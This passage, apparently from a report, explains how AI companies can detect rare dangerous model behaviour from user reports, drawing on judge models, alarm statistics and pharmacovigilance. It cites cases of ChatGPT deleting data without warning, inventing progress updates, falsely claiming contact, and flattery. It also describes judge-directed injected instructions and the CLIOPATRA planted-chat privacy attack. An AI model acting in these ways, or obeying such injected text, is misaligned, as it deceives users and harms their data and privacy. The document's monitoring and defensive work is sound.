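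*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Judge models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Without being told which faults to expect, they then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might have caused the change, quoted their evidence, and clustered the problems they found.

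In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows, with no warning or backup, and the user lost all the data. The mistake would have been hard to spot without the user's reaction. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress updates while the user waited for hours.

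Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. A worsening mood is therefore a weak signal. If the same ratio held for the danger in the running example, it would raise the probability from 1 in 100,000 to at most 2 in 100,000, whereas a flag raises it to about 20 in 100,000. The violations in the study included minor ones, such as ending eight messages in a row with the same question, and the ratio might be higher for serious dangers.

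As a check, OpenAI compared the problems found in different models. The judges reported that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. Both findings matched public feedback and release notes. This suggests that the method can detect common differences that people already knew about, but it doesn't test whether the method finds rare, unknown ones.

OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, which did better than o1. The stronger judges' severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were closer to those of human experts. They also had higher *F1 scores*. F1 combines precision with *recall*, which is another name for sensitivity:

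F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test set deliberately contained a much higher share of bad behaviour than live traffic does, so precision on the test says little about precision in use. Take two invented judges and a test set in which 30% of the conversations are bad:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations caught | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
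| F1 on the test set | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Precision on all traffic in the running example | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 250 |
| Precision on users' flagged conversations only | 1 in 110 | 1 in 14 |

Judge 2 would waste far less of the experts' time than Judge 1, even though Judge 1 scores higher on the test. Sheahan attributes the stronger models' higher F1 scores to better recall, which barely improves precision when danger is this rare. The last row is calculated as if the judges' errors were unrelated to the users'. This is optimistic, because a harmless chat that alarms a user may alarm a judge too. Even so, a judge model is much more useful for sorting flags than for searching all traffic, although sorting can't recover dangers that nobody flagged.

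### Can the company trust the judge?

GPT-5 was the strongest judge in OpenAI's test, but it was also one of the two models being judged, and models tend to overlook mistakes they would make themselves. The user's reaction can partly make up for this by supplying facts the judge lacks, as it did with the deleted spreadsheet rows, but only if the judge recognises the reaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to pick out the user messages that contained feedback. It found only 36% of them, and 61% of the messages it picked did contain feedback. Sheahan concludes that even o1 wasn't capable enough for this kind of auditing.

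Users' moods don't reveal harms that they welcome. Sharma and colleagues found people who had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, and most still expressed belief rather than regret. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tend to praise a model for going along with improper requests. Mood can also wrongly suggest harm, and *WildReward* found users complaining when a model had correctly refused. When the harm is to other people, the user's mood may reveal it only by luck. OpenAI's judges caught a case where ChatGPT helped a user make a girl cry, because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. A company therefore also needs searches that don't rely on mood, such as the one Sharma and colleagues ran.

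Whichever search it uses, the company can measure the judge's errors by having experts label a random sample of reports. Suppose the judge puts 10% of 3,000 monthly reports into one category. Experts read 300 of the reports, chosen at random, and find six that the judge wrongly left out and three that it wrongly included. The net correction is three in 300, or one percentage point, so the better estimate is 11%, give or take about two points. The experts should label the reports without seeing the judge's answers, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

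Li and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction to decide when testers have seen enough kinds of failure. In their experiment, it cut the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but the testers had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. (Another model's labels stood in for the truth, so the experiment tested the statistics and not the judge's agreement with people.)

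A random sample of 300 reports would contain only one or two from a cluster of 16, but experts can read all 16, then look for missed cases among the reports most similar to them. They may still miss reports that the language model initially described wrongly, so they should occasionally compare its one-sentence descriptions with the transcripts.

A reporter can also write text meant to mislead the judge, such as an instruction to rate the report as severe. The company can limit this by using its own stored copy of the chat instead of a pasted one, and by making the judge quote the assistant's words as evidence. Ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear in the chat. But the user wrote part of that chat and may have coaxed the assistant into saying those words, so a person should read the whole exchange before the company acts on it.

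### Privacy

Someone who submits a transcript has chosen to show it to the company, though the people mentioned in it haven't. Searching chats that nobody reported is more intrusive. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it instructs the models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few users, and has another model check the summaries. For safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster size and that final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. The research rules would remove a cluster of a few dangerous chats, so a company looking for rare dangers needs rules closer to those for safety investigations.

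Clio's privacy protections are also weaker than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio to make its summaries reveal facts from another user's conversation. The targets were artificial medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers extracted the medical history from up to 65% of these chats, and what they extracted was almost always correct. The model meant to check the summaries for private information missed major leaks.

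Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting chats or what its questions were, and the planted chats would have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the results of the 2026 studies, and they couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't test their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance.

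An attacker needs access to the summaries, so the attack is a bigger concern when a company shares them than when a few staff use them internally. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future outside studies. This should protect users better, but it will make rare dangers even harder for outsiders to find. At the prevalence in the running example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only two or three dangerous ones. An outside monitor would learn more from a weekly count of confirmed cases for each model version, with a description of the behaviour that a person had written and checked for private details.

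## When do accumulating reports justify an alarm?

Suppose a cluster averages 5 reports a day and today it has 12. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows the *Poisson distribution*, and it will reach 12 or more on about 0.5% of days. A company that watches 500 such clusters should therefore expect two or three of them to reach 12 on a typical day even if nothing has changed, so a count of 12 in one of them is not good evidence of a change on its own.

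An *alarm* is a decision that the evidence is strong enough to investigate, restrict or withdraw a model. A higher threshold prevents most false alarms but delays the true ones. Say a new fault doubles one cluster's average to 10 reports a day:

| Reports in one day that trigger an alarm | False alarms from 500 clusters | Average wait before the doubled cluster triggers one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 a day | 3 days |
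| 15 | One every 9 days | 12 days |
| 18 | One a year | 70 days |

### Many clusters and repeated looks

Statisticians have two common ways of dealing with many simultaneous tests. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5%, the company could allow each of the 500 clusters only a 0.01% chance, which puts the threshold at 16 reports. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It allows more alarms, which is reasonable if experts can dismiss the false ones with little effort.

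Testing the same cluster of reports repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If someone tests a growing total at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Anyone who keeps testing this way indefinitely will eventually get one.

One remedy is *alpha spending*, where alpha is the total probability of a false alarm that the researchers will accept. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that each test uses up part of this total, according to how much of the expected information has arrived. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the method implicitly assumes data already tested won't change later. A company that reclusters its old reports breaks this assumption.

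### Adding up evidence from day to day

A daily threshold of 18 treats a week of 10 reports a day as seven unremarkable days. The *CUSUM* method (short for cumulative sum) carries the evidence forward. Each day, the company calculates how much more likely the day's count would be if the average had risen to 10 than if it were still 5. For a count of x, the Poisson distribution gives:

likelihood ratio = 2^x × e^(−5)

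A day with five reports gives a ratio of 0.22, a day with eight gives 1.7, and a day with ten gives 6.9. The company multiplies a running score by each day's ratio and resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Most textbooks add the logarithms of the ratios instead, which is where the method gets its name. Without the reset, months of low counts could push the score so low that a new rise would take months to show.

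If nothing has changed, the score behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game, so the chance that it climbs from 1 to an alarm threshold A before the next reset is at most 1/A. Each climb takes at least a day, so a false alarm happens at most once every A days on average. Setting A to 500 × 365, or 182,500, therefore keeps 500 clusters to an average of at most one false alarm a year between them. Six days of exactly 10 reports each would raise the score to about 108,000, and a seventh would take it over the threshold. CUSUM therefore detects the doubling in about a week, compared with 70 days for a daily threshold with a similar number of false alarms.

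The disadvantage is that the company has to choose the size of rise to look for. Seven reports in a day slightly lower this score, so a rise from 5 to 7 a day could go unnoticed for a very long time.

In the running example, reports that the assistant falsely claimed to have contacted someone rose from 4 a month to 16. A score tuned to that rise goes up fourfold with each report and shrinks by about a third each day. The trade-off between false alarms and delay looks roughly like this:

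| Limit on false alarms from 500 clusters | Score needed | Typical delay | Dangerous conversations in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 500 | 18 days | 1,800 |
| One a month | 15,000 | 28 days | 2,800 |
| One a year | 182,500 | 36 days | 3,600 |

Evidence multiplies as reports accumulate, so making false alarms 365 times rarer only doubles the delay. Getting more reports shortens the delay more than allowing more false alarms does. Only one flag in five came with a description. If every flag had one, and the usual number of reports also rose fivefold, the delay in the last row would fall to about a week.

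### What vaccine monitoring has learned

American health authorities have run tests of this kind on new vaccines since 2005, using the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of records from health insurers and hospitals. They began with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in 1945. Like CUSUM, it multiplies likelihood ratios, but it never resets the score. The test ends when the score is high enough to signal a problem or low enough to rule one out.

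Wald's test also requires a guess at the size of the risk. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) explains that a wrong guess can delay a signal or cause the test to miss it. Researchers therefore developed a maximised version, *MaxSPRT*, which uses whichever increase in risk best fits the data so far. If experts expected E cases and observed a larger number O, the score is (O/E)^O × e^(−(O − E)). Fitting the risk to the data makes high scores easier to reach by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that.

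*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. The method detected the known side effects of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as *negative controls*, for which the researchers expected no effect.

Reports can also increase when the risk hasn't. In 2005, more people reported Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine, Menactra. The Datalink's health records showed no increase in risk, and vaccination continued. The same programme found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures, and doctors went back to giving the chickenpox part separately. The programme has also raised false alarms. Early in the rollout of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, the risk of Guillain–Barré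 syndrome appeared to be five times the normal level, but the increase didn't last.

Many errors come from a bad baseline. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The recorded rate of seizures had been rising, most likely because hospitals were collecting more data. An AI company would make the same mistake if it moved its feedback button to a more visible place and compared this month's reports with last year's.

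Negative controls can also help. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* uses outcomes that a vaccine shouldn't affect to estimate how far off the method usually is, then corrects the other results. An AI company could use billing complaints as a negative control. If they rise by half on the same day that reports of dangerous behaviour increase, people are probably just reporting more.

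Outside monitors have much less to work with. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on people's willingness to report and the amount of use, as well as the harm per use. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But because some entries describe many conversations, their estimate of the number of cases rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to monitor their systems after release but doesn't say how to analyse the data.

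News-based counts are also late. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 autonomous vehicle incidents and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. They tried several statistical models on the counts and concluded that no such model could determine the risk without a panel of experts to interpret the results.

### Comparing one version with another

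Instead of using last month as a baseline, a company can compare reports about a new version of its model with reports about older ones. Drug regulators call this *disproportionality analysis*. They rely on it because they usually know how many people reported a side effect but not how many took the drug. Suppose the new version has drawn 10,000 reports and the older versions 40,000:

| | False claims of contact | Everything else | Total |
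|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |
| Older versions | 20 | 39,980 | 40,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, divides one share by the other:

PRR = (30 / 10,000) / (20 / 40,000) = 6

With so few cases, the 95% range runs from about 3.4 to 10.6. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) counts a drug and a reaction as a signal if there are at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. The example easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 50.

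This means that a report about the new version is six times as likely to concern false claims of contact, not that the behaviour is six times as common. If the new version gave fewer dull answers and so drew half as many other complaints, its PRR would rise to 12 without any change in the danger. The ratio can also fall for irrelevant reasons, such as a deliberate flood of other complaints.

Unlike a drug regulator, an AI company knows how often people used each version, so it can also calculate reports per conversation. This rate doesn't depend on the number of other complaints, but it rises if people start reporting everything more often, whereas the PRR stays the same if all kinds of report rise in proportion. When the two measures disagree, the company should find out why before concluding that the model is at fault.

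The new version may also have different users. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an early analysis that linked a class of diabetes drugs to kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with other treatments for the same patients, and later studies suggested that the drugs might even protect the kidneys. If programmers adopt a new model first, the company should compare programmers' reports about it with programmers' reports about the old one. Even a careful ratio is a poor guide to the size of a risk, because such ratios correlate only moderately or weakly with the relative risks that proper studies find, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

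The method has a respectable record as a way of deciding what to investigate. Evans and colleagues applied it to 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

A larger test, EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), used the European Medicines Agency's own records. The agency looked at 405 important side effects that it had added to the official descriptions of 191 products, and checked whether the PRR would have found them sooner:

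| Result of screening with the PRR | Side effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than the usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Later than the usual methods | 79 | 19.5% |
| No signal during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The PRR's 217 early warnings came an average of 2.45 years sooner, but to get them, staff would have had to evaluate 1,561 signals, or 7.2 for each early warning. The agency concluded that it should use the PRR alongside its other methods, since more than a quarter of the side effects never produced a signal.

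More sophisticated ratios don't seem to do better. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 algorithms on seven databases and found that performance depended heavily on the threshold and hardly at all on the statistic. Precision also fell as a product got older, which is a reason to watch a new model most closely in its first weeks.

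### A test for over-represented groups

The PRR does not correct for repeated checks as reports accumulate. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues developed a test that does, and worked out what its results imply about the underlying harm. The test checks whether any group accounts for a larger share of reports than its share of users would predict. The groups can be demographic groups, batches of a medicine or, for an AI company, model versions and features.

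Over-representation is a group's share of the reports divided by its share of the users. By Bayes' rule, this equals the group's rate of reporting divided by the rate among all users. For each group, we assume that over-representation is below some limit β, and raise an alarm when the reports are strong enough evidence against that assumption.

To get from reporting to harm, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that the person is harmed. It counts false reports too, so it can be greater than 1. Substituting it into the equation gives:

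over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average report-to-incidence ratio)

If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk is at least β/b. In the earlier example, β was 1.75 and b was 1.25, which gives the bound of 1.4.

Dai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the absolute rate of harm. If group members who suffer the harm report at twice the average rate and other members report at the average rate, an over-representation of at least 1.5 means that at least (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), or 50%, of the group suffers harm.

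That calculation suits common harms. In the running example, if a group's conversations were 100 times as likely as average to be dangerous, the group would be over-represented among raw flags by only 2%, because nearly all its flags would still be false. An AI company would therefore need to run the test on reports of one specific behaviour.

Dai and colleagues offer two ways to run it. Their *sequential Z-test* counts the group's reports and raises an alarm once the count exceeds:

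t × β × s + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

t is the total number of reports so far, s is the group's share of users, k is the number of groups and α is the acceptable probability of ever wrongly accusing a group. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group exactly at the limit. The second term allows for chance, the number of groups and checking the reports any number of times. Setting C to ½ makes the guarantee exact. A smaller value, √(βs(1 − βs)), raises alarms sooner, but the guarantee holds only approximately, and only after enough reports.

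The *betting test* can be applied to the earlier example, in which 9 of 12 reports came from chats with memory switched on, although only a fifth of all chats used it. Suppose the company wants to know whether over-representation exceeds 1.5, meaning that more than 30% of reports come from chats with memory on. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from such a chat. It multiplies the stake by 1.7 if the bet is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. If the true share were 30%, the bet would be fair, because the stake would on average be multiplied by 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.

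After 9 wins and 3 losses, the stake is 1.7⁹ × 0.7³, or about 41. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game goes on. So if the company were testing only memory, it could raise an alarm at a stake of 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it were testing 20 features, the threshold would be 20/0.05, or 400, and a stake of 41 would be too low. At the same proportion of wins, the stake would reach about 480 after 20 reports.

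The threshold stays the same no matter how often the company checks the reports. The real test also starts its bets at zero and adjusts their size as reports come in, so it would usually need a few more reports than this.

### The vaccine and mortgage trials

Dai and colleagues replayed real reports to the American vaccine register VAERS in the order in which they arrived. They selected those that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine, and tested 29 groups by age and sex with α at 10%. In every version, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm. The table shows the number of reports this took and the date in 2021:

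| Over-representation tested (β) | Fast Z-test | Exact Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

The tests next raised an alarm for boys aged 12 to 17, after 241 to 612 reports, between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and set β at 2, the fast Z-test raised an alarm within 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 shuffles and the exact Z-test in about 20.

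The result is impressive, but the researchers knew to look at myocarditis. Someone monitoring reports at the time might have had to test 1,000 symptoms, which would have raised the betting test's threshold from 290 to 290,000. Reaching that would have taken somewhat more than twice as many reports, so an alarm in spring or early summer still seems plausible.

The mortgage trial was harder. It used 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had turned down in 2019, in 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. No reports existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them. In one version, people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, and in another they were the least likely. The table shows the average number of reports before an alarm, with the true relative risk of the first group identified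 in brackets:

| β | Who complains most | Fast Z-test | Exact Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | People with healthy finances | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| 1.2 | People with weak finances | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.6 | People with healthy finances | 886 (1.68) | 11,755 (1.73) | 4,157 (1.82) |
| 1.6 | People with weak finances | 271 (1.05) | 4,668 (1.72) | 1,688 (1.71) |

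In the last row, the fast Z-test raised an alarm after 271 reports, but the groups it flagged were, on average, hardly worse off than anyone else. The betting test needed six times as many reports, and the groups it flagged had a real problem. It seems the best of the three for a company that wants to act on the result, but it is slow when the over-representation is small. A cluster that gets 16 reports a month would take more than two years to reach even 403.

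### Where the assumptions fail

The test treats each group's share of users as known. An AI company can measure this share, but it changes quickly. If a new version goes from 10% of conversations to 40% during its rollout and the company still uses 10%, the version's share of reports will look four times too high even if the version is safe. Dai and colleagues note that variants of the test can handle changing shares. The company should compare each report with the shares on the day of the conversation.

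The limit on differences in reporting is much harder to defend. In the mortgage simulations, the group most inclined to report had a report-to-incidence ratio between 1.4 and 2.7 times the average, depending on who complained. If b is 2.7, an over-representation of 1.75 implies only that the relative risk is at least 0.65, so the group could be safer than average. Early users of a new AI model may well be enthusiasts who report far more than other people, so for a new version the company should probably wait for an over-representation of 4 or 5 before acting, and treat 1.75 as a reason to keep watching.

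The reports also need to be independent, though Dai and colleagues say other models of how reports arrive could replace this assumption. If each of the 12 people in the memory example persuaded a friend to send a matching report, the stake would be 41 squared, or nearly 1,700, far above the threshold of 400. News coverage can prompt matching reports on a much larger scale.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a test that compares groups can't detect a danger that affects all of them equally. If every version of the model falsely claims to have contacted people equally often, no version will be over-represented in the reports. The company also needs CUSUM or a similar method to compare the total number of reports with the past.

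### Investigate, restrict or roll back

A statistical alarm shows that reports have increased more than chance would explain. The company's response should then depend on how likely the danger is to be real, and on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real danger.

Write p for that probability, F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss. If the company acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

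p > F / (F + M)

The rule can be applied separately to each response, from the mildest to the most drastic. F is then the extra cost of the stronger response if the model is harmless, and M is the extra harm if the company stops at the milder one and the danger is real. With invented costs, where 1 unit is the cost of a short investigation:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
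|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Restrict, for example by switching off memory | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Roll back to the previous version | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The European Medicines Agency's figure of 7.2 evaluations per early warning is a rough starting point. If the company's alarms were about as reliable, each would have about a 14% chance of indicating real danger. That easily justifies an investigation but not yet a restriction.

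Experts would first read the transcripts. Suppose they find the behaviour in most of them, and the company judges this result to be 5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The probability that the danger is real then rises to 45%, and the company should switch off memory while it continues to investigate.

Next the company can run an experiment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) treats an incident report as a causal claim and tests it by running an AI agent many times with the suspected hazard and many times without it. If the agent caused harm in 6 of 20 sessions with the hazard and in none of 20 without it, a difference at least this large would have about a 1% probability of occurring by chance. The paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of incidents tested. If the company considers the result 10 times as likely when the danger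 is real as when it is not, and independent of what the transcripts showed, the probability that the danger is real rises to 89% and the company should roll the model back. If the agent caused no harm in 20 sessions with the hazard, the true rate of harm in such sessions could still be as high as 14%.

OpenAI went through similar stages with the flattering version of GPT-4o, first changing the system prompt and eventually rolling the model back completely. The rollback was easier because an older version was ready, and under the rule above, an easier response is worth using at a lower probability. A company can therefore act sooner if it keeps the previous model available and builds features that it can switch off separately.

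For the most serious dangers, such as usable help with a biological weapon, M may be so large that one confirmed case justifies restricting the model.

The weakest part of the rule is that somebody has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The company bears the losses from a false alarm, while its users and other people suffer most of the harm from a miss. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, its threshold for restricting the model would rise from 25% to 77%, and it would do nothing on evidence that should have led it to switch off memory. Dai and colleagues' proposal for aggregated individual reporting links each action to a condition in the reports. A company could publish those conditions, and how it weighed the two errors, before the reports arrive, when it has less reason to favour a high threshold.

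## What happens when reporters have motives of their own?

People who send reports may also gain or lose from an alarm. A user may want an old model back, a competitor may want bad publicity for a rival, and a lawyer may want evidence for a case.

Reports can be wrong because of *random error*, where people misjudge a chat in no particular direction; *honest bias*, where people sincerely make the same mistake; or *strategic reporting*, where people say whatever will get the result they want. Adding more reporters helps only with random error.

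Suppose people rate how dangerous a model's behaviour is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the right answer is 3. Random error moves each rating by about 2 points. An honest bias, such as irritation at the model's tone, adds 1 point to everyone's rating. Strategic reporters, who make up a tenth of the group, always answer 10. Taken one at a time, these problems affect the average rating as follows:

| Number of raters | Random error | Honest bias | Strategic reporting |
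|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.7 |

With 10,000 raters, the company would be very confident of a wrong answer. It can measure an honest bias by asking the same people to rate anchor cases, then subtract that bias from their ratings. Strategic reporters are harder to correct for because they react to the correction. For example, if the company throws out every rating of 10, they can answer 8 instead.

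### Why people flag

Most flags on social media probably come from people who mean well. More than half of the 25 users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought everyone had a responsibility to flag bad content, and some compared it to picking up litter. The interviewees mostly followed their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules.

Some participants flagged posts because friends had asked them to. Most said they looked at the post first, but one admitted that he might not. He also "liked" offensive posts to make them spread, hoping that more people would flag them and the platform would act faster. Nobody admitted to misusing flags, although participants knew of people who had. Interviews are a poor way to count malicious flags, since few people will confess to sending them.

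A flag doesn't show why someone submitted it. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) describes how Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing, from a British soap opera, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Facebook later restored it and apologised. Some of those users may have sincerely thought the picture broke the rules, and others may have wanted gay couples off the site, but their flags would have looked the same. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) lists political objections, organised campaigns and personal vendettas as other motives.

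AI models give people some further reasons to report, or not to:

| Motive | Likely effect on reports |
|---|---|
| Dislike of refusals | Users report a correct refusal as harmful |
| Attachment to an older model | Users exaggerate the faults of its replacement and keep quiet about its own |
| Commercial rivalry | Competitors provoke failures and publicise the worst |
| Litigation | Lawyers and claimants send many reports of one harm, often long after it happened |
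| Bounties | People look for whatever pays, and may provoke it |
| Fear of reprisal | Employees, and users who broke the rules themselves, say nothing |

Users' attachment to a model is a particular problem when the danger is flattery, because the people most attached to a flattering model are probably the least likely to report it. Many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

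A self-interested report can still be true. A competitor's transcript may show a real fault, and an injured person has a good reason to hire a lawyer. When a reporter has a motive, the company should therefore check the evidence rather than discard it.

### What lawsuits do to the numbers

Drug and vaccine regulators have measured the effects of litigation on reporting. VAERS, the American vaccine register, accepts reports from anyone. *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database* (Orac, 2006), a doctor's blog post, describes how James Laidler tested this by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report went into the database, and staff removed it only after asking his permission.

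Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched the register for reports that mentioned lawyers or legal action. According to Orac, who read the full paper, litigation-related reports rose from 7 in 2000 to 213 in 2002, excluding those about the Lyme disease vaccine. By then they made up 35% of reports of autism and 87% of non-allergy reports that mentioned thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. The search probably missed some cases, so the true shares may have been higher. Anyone who took the yearly totals at face value could have mistaken an increase in litigation for a growing danger.

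Lawyers' reports are concentrated on a few products, so an average across all products would hide how common they are for those few. Lawyers submitted only 3.1% of the 3.7 million American drug reports examined in *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events before and during a pandemic*, but 49.2% of those about one bladder drug in *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*.

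Litigation can also hide a danger. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes how two officials at the FDA, the American drug regulator, compared statistical signals with and without litigation-related reports. About 90% of the signals were the same, but about 4% appeared only after the officials removed those reports.

In the earlier comparison of model versions, for example, false claims of contact gave the new version a proportional reporting ratio of 6. If a lawsuit over an older version brought in another 180 reports of the same behaviour, the older versions' count would rise from 20 to 200 and the ratio would fall to 0.6. The new version would then look safer than the old ones, although it had not changed.

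Comparing reporters with different incentives can reveal the distortion. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, examined reports linking tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, to the death of bone tissue. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of these reports in the FDA's database. The reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the proportional reporting ratio, was 157.9 among all reports but 6.33 among those from health professionals. It was 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, which both had fewer solicited reports. The lawyers' reports seem to have exaggerated an association that other people had also noticed, though a ratio of 6 doesn't prove that the drug caused the bone death.

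An AI company could compare reports from lawyers, ordinary users and professionals such as therapists in the same way. It would have to ask reporters whether they were involved in a legal claim, and some would lie. The FDA's label for lawyers also misses people who file their own reports on a lawyer's advice.

Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, examined 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs and found no significant relationship between the number of reports and the volume of law firms' television advertisements seeking injured patients. Lawyers can file reports for clients they already have, so the number of reports needn't follow the number of advertisements. Reports did rise and fall with FDA safety actions, Google searches and news coverage.

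### What publicity does

News coverage can change what people report without giving anyone a reason to lie. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of side effects before and after the media covered patients' complaints:

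| Period | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| During newspaper coverage | 25.5 |
| During television coverage | 79.25 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television news items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect a drug to harm them feel worse or blame it for ordinary symptoms. Some patients may instead have had real problems and learned from the news that they could report them, and we can't distinguish the two explanations by counting reports.

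Official warnings don't reliably increase reporting. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared FDA alerts for 43 drugs with invented alerts dated five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least 50% for 7 drugs in the six months after the real alert, and for 7 after the invented one. The invented dates came earlier in each drug's life, when reports were often growing anyway, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, found no immediate jump in reports for any of 11 medicines that European regulators had placed under extra monitoring, though they found some gradual increase.

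Vivid stories about patients may have more influence than official notices. Because the effect varies so much, a company shouldn't discount every report that follows a news story by the same amount.

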